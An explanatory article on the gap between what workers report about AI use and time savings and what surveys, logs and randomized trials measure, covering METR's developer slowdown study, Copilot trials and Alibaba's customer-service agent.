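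When people don't know a quantity, they look for hints in the question. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked German adults how much television they watched each day. Only 16% reported more than two and a half hours when that was the highest answer, compared with 38% when "up to two and a half hours" was the lowest. People seem to assume that the middle of the scale is typical and place themselves in relation to it. A survey about time saved with a middle answer of "one to two hours per week" may therefore get lower results than one with a middle answer of "one to two hours per day".

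People can also mistake less effort for less time. *How cognitive load affects duration judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010) combined 117 experiments in which people judged how long something had lasted. When participants didn't know in advance that they would have to judge the time, demanding activities seemed longer, relative to their actual length, than easier ones. When they did know, the effect reversed. Workers usually don't know in advance that a survey will ask about their week, so an afternoon that AI made easier may seem shorter in memory than it was. Most of these experiments lasted only seconds or minutes, though, and the effect may differ for a whole afternoon.

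A survey that Macao News reported suggests that people can feel more productive with AI without saving time. In it, 84% of respondents said they felt more productive, yet a third said that learning, using and checking AI took as much time as doing all the work themselves. These shares add up to about 117%, so at least one respondent in six must have said both. Some of them may have meant that their work was better rather than faster, which would make both answers true.

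Another common error is to remember successes and forget the rest. Suppose a worker uses AI for ten tasks, saves 30 minutes on seven of them and loses 40 minutes on each of the other three. She saves an average of nine minutes per task, but if she remembers only the tasks that went well, she will say that AI saves her half an hour each time. Such losses seem to be common. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by the software company WalkMe in which half of 2,037 US workers had at some point spent longer on AI than the task would have taken by hand.

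Workers may also leave out time they don't regard as part of the task. Newport's *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* discusses a survey of 6,000 digital workers who reported saving an average of 11 hours a week, although only 13% saw any improvement in their company's performance. Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute that studied them, suggests that they didn't count time spent waiting for AI agents to finish or switching between tools. This could explain part of the mismatch, though even real savings may not show up in a company's results.

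People may also overstate how much time AI saves them by leaving out the time they spend correcting its output. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees, reported by Quartz, 85% said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. Workday, which sells personnel software, estimated that correcting and rewriting AI's output used up about 37% of the time saved. If employees didn't subtract that time from their answers, a reported saving of five hours would be just over three.

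### A new idea of normal speed

Once people are used to working with AI, their idea of how long work normally takes can change. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who use generative AI every day. Participants compared even their manual work with the faster pace they had with AI. One said a workflow that used to take three or four days now took 15 to 30 minutes. Another found it frustrating to go back to manual research, because a full day's work by hand took less than half an hour with AI.

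This change could bias estimates in either direction. Someone who now finds manual work painfully slow may exaggerate how long it used to take. She may also have become slower at it. Suppose she used to write a script in four hours and now does it in two with AI, but would need five hours by hand because she is out of practice. She could truthfully say that AI makes her 2.5 times as fast as she would be without it today, although she is only twice as fast as she was before AI. But someone who thinks of two hours as the normal time may no longer notice that AI is helping.

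The new pace can also hide work. Participants said in the interviews that they repeatedly explained the same context to the AI, refined their prompts and tested the results, but that others didn't see this effort when judging their productivity. Some worked in organizations where certain teams could not use AI for privacy or security reasons. Those teams looked slow next to colleagues with AI, even when their work was just as demanding. With 14 participants, the study can show that these errors occur, but not how common or large they are.

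### Accepting more code and feeling more productive

Programmers can see how much code AI produces for them, and this may influence how productive they feel. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program as part of their research. Those who used AI for programming rated how much they agreed with nine statements about how their main tool had affected their programming, and each person's average rating was their score for perceived productivity. The 623 people with scores averaged 3.9 out of 5.

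The best single predictor of a scientist's perceived productivity score was how many lines of generated code they typically accepted at once. The correlation was 0.31, which explains 9.6% of the differences in scores. One of the nine statements used for the score was about producing more lines of code, but the correlation was still 0.28 after O'Brien and colleagues removed it.

Scientists with less programming experience also felt they gained more, as did those who used less testing, code review and version control (software that tracks changes to code). Experience made little difference among those who used these practices often. People who rarely check AI's code may feel most productive because they don't see its mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by how well it works.

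But the study did not measure anyone's output or the quality of their code, so the feelings could be accurate. A novice may really gain more from AI than an expert, and someone who writes only simple, repetitive scripts can safely accept more lines at once. Scientists who accept a large block may rewrite much of it later. The sample was not random and consisted mainly of academics at US universities, most of whom used ChatGPT rather than a specialized coding tool.

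Most employers of programmers can't correct such impressions either. For *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries and found that most of their organizations had no objective measures of productivity or quality. Respondents reported substantial gains, which Giray and colleagues treat as opinions rather than measured results.

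### People who hide their use of AI

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tested for it by asking 338 university students about their own use of AI and then about their peers' use. People who are reluctant to admit to a behavior may be more honest about how common it is among their friends. About 60% of the students said they used AI themselves, but their answers put use among their peers at almost 90%, according to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025).

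Imas believes the truth is close to 90%. The researchers showed the two percentages to a separate group of people, who mostly explained the gap by saying that students don't want to admit to using AI, but this is only an opinion about other people's motives. KQED pointed out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. If the true figure were 75%, students would understate their own use and overstate their peers' use by equal amounts.

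At one liberal arts college, the gap between students' own reported AI use and their estimate of their peers' use almost disappeared. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 62.0% of 474 students surveyed there reported using AI at least occasionally during the semester, and that they thought 64.5% of their peers used it regularly for schoolwork. If the first question had also been limited to regular use for schoolwork, fewer students would have said yes and the gap would have been larger.

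Workers can have good reasons to hide AI use too. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted the employee 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI, but only 24% of the time when the employee had. In a company survey covered by Euronews (2026), 39% of workers admitted handing in AI-assisted work without disclosing it, and 30% had taken credit for results that AI had largely produced. Most workplaces don't require disclosure, so these workers were not necessarily breaking a rule, but their managers would probably underestimate how much of the team's work involves AI.

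Workers may be hiding their AI use less often. According to Lichtenberg, the share of workers in WalkMe's surveys who had passed off AI's work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. If people have also become more honest in surveys, reported AI use could rise even if actual use stayed the same.

### People who exaggerate their use of AI

Where employers reward AI use, workers have an incentive to exaggerate it. McEachran (2026), in *Faking it*, reports a survey by Visier, a workforce analytics company, in which 48% of 1,000 US workers admitted to exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. Visier's head of research said this was more likely where employers require AI use or seem to judge people by it. In the survey reported by Macao News, 16% of respondents said they sometimes pretended to use AI, partly because of pressure from their superiors.

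These surveys show that many people exaggerate, but not by how much. Someone who exaggerates to her boss may still answer an anonymous survey honestly. The same person can even exaggerate to some people and downplay to others. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 28.4% of Generation Z workers exaggerated their AI use and 13.5% downplayed it, depending on whom they were talking to (Fortune, 2025).

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how incentives can inflate even usage logs. The study examined the text of every question that employees of a Chinese medical-device company asked its AI assistant. Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month, so the company required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

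Among employees who used the assistant under this rule, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues found that 31% of queries were exact repeats of an employee's earlier questions or had nothing to do with work. If that share applied to an employee with 200 recorded queries, at most 138 were useful, so the logged total was at least 45% higher than her real use.

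The company later halved the target, but its branches told their staff at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Sales data covered only about 500 employees, and the branches that switched early may have differed from the others, although sales had followed similar trends before the change. The effect on filler is easier to trust because the researchers could read the queries.

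### Which errors disappear in an average

A larger sample removes errors only if they are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. Most of the errors above fail at least one of these conditions:

| Error | Effect on reported use or gain | Does a larger sample help? |
|---|---|---|
| misremembering how long a task took | either direction | yes, for random errors |
| misjudging the time without AI | either direction | only for the random part |
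| taking hints from the answer options | towards the middle of the scale | no |
| mistaking less effort for less time | too high | no |
| forgetting failures, waiting and corrections | too high | no |
| a new idea of normal speed | either direction | not if colleagues change together |
| hiding AI use | too low | no |
| exaggerating AI use | too high | no |

Opposite biases can roughly cancel out by chance. Suppose that 60 of a firm's 100 employees use AI. If 15 of them hide it and 10 of the other employees pretend to use it, 55% will say in a survey that they use AI. That is close to the truth, although a quarter of the staff gave a false answer. The biases may stop cancelling out if the firm requires employees to use AI. If the 15 stop hiding their use and another 10 non-users start pretending, reported use will rise from 55% to 80%, while actual use stays at 60%.

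Errors that cancel out in an average can still distort comparisons between people. If workers misjudge how often they use AI, a survey will count some heavy users as light users and some light users as heavy users. The two groups will then look more alike than they are, and AI's effect on pay or output will seem smaller than it is. This is one reason a survey may estimate the average time saving fairly well but identify poorly which workers save the most.

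### Remedies that researchers have tested

Diaries have done well in tests. Gershuny, Harms and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Self-Report Time-Use Diaries against Objective Instruments in Real Time*, asked volunteers to keep a diary for a day while wearing an automatic camera. For the 131 people with usable records, the diaries agreed well with the pictures, both on average and for individuals. Knowing they were being recorded may have made the volunteers more careful than usual. A worker could keep a similar diary of when she used AI, including the time she spent waiting for it and correcting its output.

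Reminders of other events can help people recall a longer period. In *Event History Calendars and Question List Surveys* (2001), Belli, Shay and Stafford randomly assigned about 600 people to a standard questionnaire or to an interview built around a calendar of events in their lives. Both groups answered questions about a period two years earlier, and the researchers compared their answers with those the same people had given about that period one year before. The calendar led to better reports of several things, including weeks of unemployment. An interviewer could use the same approach to ask about projects a worker finished before and after she started using AI.

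Breaking a question into concrete parts can make answers less accurate. *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports* (Belli, Schwarz and colleagues, 2000) compared people's reports of their phone calls with records of the calls. People reported too many calls when asked about different kinds separately. A survey that asks separately about time saved on email, reports and code could inflate the total in the same way, because small overestimates for each task add up. Asking about one task that the worker did yesterday avoids this problem, but a single task may not represent her week.

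*The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence, warns that methods for reducing social desirability bias sometimes confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive than it did before. One such method uses a random device, such as a coin, so that no one can tell what an individual's answer means. Imas considers it less effective when people don't want to admit something even to themselves. Indirect questions about colleagues avoid that difficulty, but the answers depend on how well people know what their colleagues do.

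Logs don't rely on people remembering how often they use AI, but the medical-device company's experience shows that workers can manipulate them, especially when pay depends on the count. Being able to read the queries helped Gong and colleagues, but many employees would not want their employer to read theirs.

All these methods improve people's reports of what they did, but not their estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. To measure that, researchers have to time people working without AI, as METR did with the developers who thought AI had sped them up.

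## Trials that timed people and also asked them

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves by choosing at random who uses it, or on which tasks. Suppose a developer flips a coin before each task and uses AI only if it lands heads. Hard tasks are as likely as easy ones to be done with AI, so over many tasks the two groups should be about equally hard. If the tasks done with AI take much less time on average, AI is the likely reason. If she chose the tasks herself, she would probably use AI on the ones that suit it best, and the comparison would be unfair.

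Researchers who time people working with and without AI can also ask them how much time it saved, then check their answers against the measured difference. This is the most direct test of self-reports about AI, but few studies have done it. In the best-known one, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In an older one, programmers seem to have underestimated a large gain in speed.

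### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects to which they had each contributed, on average, for five years and with 1,500 commits. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code.

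Each developer first listed real tasks of about two hours or less, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They usually recorded their screens, and they wrote down how many minutes they actively worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for later. METR paid them $150 an hour.

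The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so AI could not improve the result simply by producing more code or splitting the work into more pull requests, as it can in trials that count output.

A coin flip doesn't guarantee that the groups are equal. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, since developers had expected them to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

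log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else. The change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. It came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes when AI was allowed.

Hardly anyone had expected this. METR had also described the trial to outside experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

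| Who estimated AI's effect | When | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | without seeing the results | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | without seeing the results | −38% |
| the 16 developers | before the coin flips | −24% |
| the 16 developers | after the study | −20% |
| *measured* | | *+19%* |

The perception gap after the study was 39 percentage points, which METR rounds to 40. The developers' forecasts had been off by 43 points, so weeks of work with and without AI brought their estimates only 4 points closer to the measured result.

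The size of the perceived gain depends a little on how the answers are averaged. The final survey asked each developer for a single factor covering all their tasks, where 2 meant twice as fast. Becker and colleagues converted these factors to ratios of times before averaging, which gives a smaller gain than averaging the factors directly.

### What the developers got right

The developers were good at reporting how long each task took. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reported times. They also forecast reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

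The developers misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. A developer could have compared her average recorded times with and without AI, but she had only about 15 tasks of different sizes, so she would not have seen a clear pattern by glancing at the list.

The developers could also tell to some extent which tasks AI would help with more. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down most where they had predicted the least benefit. An engineer may therefore be right that AI helps her more with tests than with design, even if she is wrong that it saves her time overall.

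### Why AI slowed them down without their noticing

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who had noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore consider the developers' overoptimism about the AI a likely cause of the slowdown they hadn't noticed. They examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: this overoptimism, the developers' existing knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliable output, and its lack of knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change.

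Developers lost time to the unreliable output. They accepted less than 44% of the code Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand. In the recordings, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

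The trial provides only limited evidence about why the developers didn't notice. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some found this less tiring, while others noticed no difference. People may remember easier work as taking less time, which would explain both their estimates and why 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may also have kept using it because they valued the ease itself or expected to get better with it.

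### Objections to the result

The trial had only sixteen developers, and one person's tasks tend to resemble each other, so the 246 tasks provide less information than 246 independent observations would. Becker and colleagues found somewhat wider intervals when they allowed for this by resampling developers as well as tasks. *Counting the Bandages*, which reanalyzed the public data, reports that an interval designed for small samples just includes zero. In its analysis, the size of the slowdown also depends on how it is measured. The regression on logarithms, which describes proportional changes across tasks, gives 19%. The estimated increase in total hours is 24%, or 34% without the correction for difficulty. AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

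The perception gap is more certain than the slowdown. Even if AI had no effect, the developers' estimate of a 20% saving would have been 20 points too high. The estimate would be right only if the true effect lay far outside METR's published interval.

Lack of practice may have held the developers back. Almost all had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. However, AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that expertise might help. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study and had misreported this. AI had slowed that developer down, and counting both moves the estimated effect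 for experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to show whether expertise helps.

Some developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, and three of 54 recordings of tasks without AI showed someone using it anyway. Becker and colleagues found no sign that either problem explains the slowdown, but their subgroups are too small to rule out a contribution. They also warn against applying the result to most programmers, since the developers in the trial were maintaining about a million lines of code that they knew well, and AI may help much more with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

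### The follow-up and the people who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The method was largely the same, but pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour.

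| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI speeds up work, but both intervals include zero. The effect is smaller among new developers, though the two intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance. The difference is still a little surprising, because the first trial's explanations suggest that AI should help more on smaller, less mature projects.

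METR considers the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were now unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part at all. One member of the original group wanted to help but felt torn about returning, adding "I really like using AI!" The trial therefore lacked the developers who expected the most from AI. The lower pay probably kept more of them away.

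Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had also held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The saving across all ten is 23%. If she withholds the four, the measured saving will be only 5%, however accurate the timing.

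Some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the unfinished tasks would have taken especially long by hand, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer may spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task took 20 minutes of her active time but an hour from start to finish. If it would have taken 40 minutes by hand, AI halved the time on the first measure and lengthened it by 50% on the second. Several developers told METR that they found it difficult to report their time when they worked this way.

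AI had also changed the work itself. Some developers chose tasks to suit agents, and some produced different amounts of documentation and testing depending on whether they could use AI. METR thinks the tasks in both trials probably fall between old and new tasks, so the results don't exactly measure the uplift on either.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the speed-up for these developers. It says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error, but may include the most enthusiastic AI users, whose productivity matters most to the question. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though its data are only weak evidence of how much more.

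The 19% slowdown was measured among experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools on code they knew well, so it is not evidence that current AI slows programmers down.

METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from withholding tasks that suit AI, but the task might not resemble their real work. Assigning each person to work only with AI or only without it would avoid this selection of tasks, but would put off even more of those who dislike working without AI. Recruiting a fair comparison group gets harder as people's opinion of AI improves.

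### A large gain that programmers may have underestimated

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found an error in the opposite direction. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose 45 to have access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including internet searches. They timed each programmer until the code passed all 12 automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more.

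Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average.

Peng and colleagues call this an underestimate, but they compare a gain in productivity with a reduction in time. Taking 55.8% less time means working 2.26 times as fast, a productivity gain of 126%. If participants meant a 35% gain in productivity, they thought Copilot had cut their time by only 26%. If they meant 35% less time, they were much closer to the measured effect, and their average answer was inside its confidence interval. Their average answer is below the measured effect on either reading, so they probably underestimated the gain.

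The programmers who did the task without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration of it and then estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average was also 35%, which makes the Copilot users' figure look less like a judgment based on experience. Both groups may have given a number that sounded reasonable for a promising new tool. The Copilot users had done the exercise only once, so they had no timing of their own without Copilot to compare with.

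*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this trial with METR's and suggests that AI can exceed expectations on small, well-defined tasks, while even senior developers fail to foresee its drawbacks in large real projects. This plausibly explains why the measured effects differed. But the change in time was −56% in one trial and +19% in the other, a difference of 75 points, while participants' estimates differed by about 15 points at most. If people tend to answer "20 or 30 percent" whatever happens, they will overestimate small effects and underestimate large ones. Two trials can't establish this tendency, especially with such different participants, but they show that self-reports aren't always too high.

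### Microsoft's diary study

Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, combined opinions with activity logs in an ordinary workplace. In the summer of 2023, they recruited engineers at Microsoft and randomly assigned those new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to go without it. Participants filled in a short diary each working day. The researchers also had records of participants' coding activity for the six weeks before the study and the three weeks during it.

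Among the people who used Copilot, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that such tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. At the end, both new and existing Copilot users commented on how it affected the way they worked. Of these comments, 84% were positive, and saving time was the most common theme.

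The logs showed no significant effect on the number of pull requests, the amount of code changed or the time spent coding. These results don't establish that the engineers imagined the benefits. Only 35 people in the Copilot group and 29 in the comparison group remained in the final analysis. For the amount of code changed, Butler and colleagues calculate a statistical power of 0.06, so the study had only about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Its power was much higher for pull requests, where the estimated effect was close to zero.

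About a quarter of the comparison group used AI anyway, and a quarter of the Copilot group never used it. The researchers left these people out of the analysis, which can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. Many engineers also did little coding during the three weeks because of meetings, planning or vacations.

More importantly, the opinions and the logs measure different things. An engineer who finds Copilot useful because it replaces web searches or writes tedious comments may be right, even if she submits the same number of pull requests. The study shows that people can come to like a tool more without a visible rise in their output. It doesn't measure a perception gap, because the diaries and surveys contain no average estimate of time saved to compare with measured time.

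### Is the perception gap historical too?

METR's second trial does not show how reliable participants' claims were. METR reports that some participants described very high speed-ups, but it gives no average estimate to compare with the measured times. Even with an average, the missing developers and tasks would make the comparison hard to interpret.

The closest newer test, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used very short tasks instead of programming. Its three experiments had 2,691 participants and used tasks that each take less than five minutes by hand, such as adding two numbers, naming Olympic medalists and editing text. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long such tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Others did the tasks, and a random subset of them had to use the chatbot.

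| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds (56%) |
| measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds (8%) |

The gap is 48 percentage points, similar to the 43-point error in the forecasts of METR's developers. People predicted their time without AI fairly well, and most of the error came from their time with it, which was twice what they had predicted. On the easier half of the tasks, AI added ten seconds. Writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds and reading the answer another 38, and people seem to forget these steps when they imagine asking a chatbot. They expected a human helper to save them only about 11 seconds, far less than they expected from AI.

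Practice did not correct the error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or by hand, then let them choose. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand, and were more likely to believe it was faster. This fits METR's trial, in which developers lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20%. But two tasks give people very little experience, and someone who uses AI all day has far more opportunity to learn.

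*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar result from a closely related experiment. Tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than people had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and made no clear difference on the easy ones, although people had expected it to speed up both.

In these experiments, published in 2026, people still overestimated AI's benefits, so the perception gap isn't confined to the coding tools of early 2025. But the experiments are weak evidence about engineers. The researchers timed different people from those who made the predictions, so the experiments don't show that any individual was wrong about their own work. Participants also predicted savings in advance, while most surveys ask about savings afterwards. And typing a prompt can cancel out the time saved on a one-minute task, which is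 much less likely when an agent does a day's work.

In some studies of programmers, perceptions and measurements at least agree in direction. In a controlled experiment described in *Echoes of AI* (2025), programmers with AI had a 30.7% shorter median time on a Java task and also felt more productive. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' survey answers with logs from their code editors. In the survey, 82.3% said that AI tools had increased their productivity. In the logs, the number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among others. But developers who use AI may differ from the rest in many ways, and typing more does not necessarily mean accomplishing more. Neither study shows whether people overestimate the size of their gain.

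### Has only one study asked and timed the same people?

METR says that, to its knowledge, only its early-2025 trial has collected survey and field-experiment results from the same population on the same measure. Most comparisons between surveys and experiments involve different people and different years, since many of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and the surveys are mostly newer. When people in a recent survey report a larger gain than an older experiment measured, the reason could be exaggeration, better AI or both.

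People sometimes shorten METR's statement to the claim that only one study has ever asked and timed the same people. That version is false, since Peng and colleagues did both in 2022. Their study doesn't contradict the original wording, because it used a set exercise instead of people's normal work. The other candidates also miss at least one of the conditions:

| Study | Normal work? | Same people asked and measured? | Same quantity? |
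|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, time on the tasks |
| Peng and colleagues | no | yes | roughly, but in unclear units |
| Butler and colleagues | yes | yes | no, opinions and activity |
| Yu and colleagues | no | no | yes, time on the tasks |

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* followed doctors in one medical group who tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The study was not an experiment, but it included both reported and logged time savings. Most doctors reported saving hours each week on record-keeping outside clinic hours. The records system logged an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week.

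This looks like another overestimate, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The survey covered all work on records outside clinic hours, while the logged figure covers only notes, written at any time of day. The survey also included every participating doctor, but the logged figure includes only the 45 of 79 who used the scribe most. If those doctors saved more time than the others, the real gap was larger than it appears. The scribe was not randomly assigned, so something else could also have changed how long the notes took. METR's narrow statement holds in all of these cases, although there might be an exception in another profession.

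One such trial is not enough to correct surveys reliably for the perception gap. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when the tasks actually took 19% longer. They overstated the saving by 39 points, and their tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, their median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast, which implies a time saving of 67%. Subtracting 39 points leaves a saving of 28%, or a speed-up of about 1.4. Dividing the reported speed-up by 1.5 instead gives about 2. Both corrections fit the 2025 trial exactly, so the trial can't show which, if either, would hold for people using agents a year later.

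## Randomized trials in ordinary workplaces

A company that introduces an AI tool can choose at random which employees get it first, then compare the two groups using records it keeps anyway, such as completed code changes or the length of customer chats. These trials can include thousands of people, whereas neither of METR's trials had more than 57 participants. But the main workplace trials ran between 2022 and 2024, so even those published in 2026 tested much weaker AI than workers use now.

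### An AI agent in customer service

Randomized workplace trials of AI agents are still rare. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report one from August 2024 at Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent that chatted with customers by itself. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The company's systems recorded 680,676 chats from the two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent and the 17 days after.

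Alibaba considered only 5.8% of chats standardized enough for the agent. Average chat duration fell by 3.2% overall, by 16.8% for eligible chats and by 1.8% for the rest. Workers still handled the ineligible chats themselves, but left them less often to deal with other customers. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale for eligible chats and rose by 0.09 for the others.

The agent finished 35% of its chats without a worker taking over. If it had handled every eligible chat (5.8% of all chats), it would have finished about 2% of all chats without a takeover (0.35 × 5.8%). Based on these figures, that is the upper limit on the fully delegated share, and it includes chats that a worker may have watched.

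Chats that the agent finished alone took 65% less time than similar chats handled by a person. When a worker had to step in because of a technical problem, the chat took 19% longer than if a person had handled it from the start. It took 41% longer if the system called for help only after the customer had become frustrated. These comparisons rely on matching similar chats, so they are less certain than the overall result.

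The 3.2% fall in duration doesn't directly measure labor saved either. Workers handled about three chats at once, and a chat that the agent finishes alone may take hardly any of a worker's attention. The labor saved could therefore be larger than the fall in duration, or smaller if supervision is tiring or distracting.

Alibaba had tested a simpler tool in January and February 2024. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 workers with less than a year of experience, about half of whom had access to the tool. On average, the tool made service faster and improved ratings, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. Among the workers who had the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, possibly because these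 workers spent longer away from each chat when they used the tool.

### A coding assistant at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. All three companies gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which was then only a code-completion tool. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

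| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 – April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July – December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | September – October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| *combined* | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The intervals follow from the published standard errors. They are wide because many developers never tried Copilot and because output varies a lot from week to week. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft's gets almost two thirds of the weight, although the manufacturer had twice as many developers.

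Accenture also ran an earlier trial, which it abandoned after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. The incomplete data suggest that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. The data are poor enough to justify leaving it out, but one more trial could easily change the combined result.

The number of pull requests is a poor measure of their quality. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is a good sign. But at Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers there may have been accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether it worked, which would also explain why they compiled much more often.

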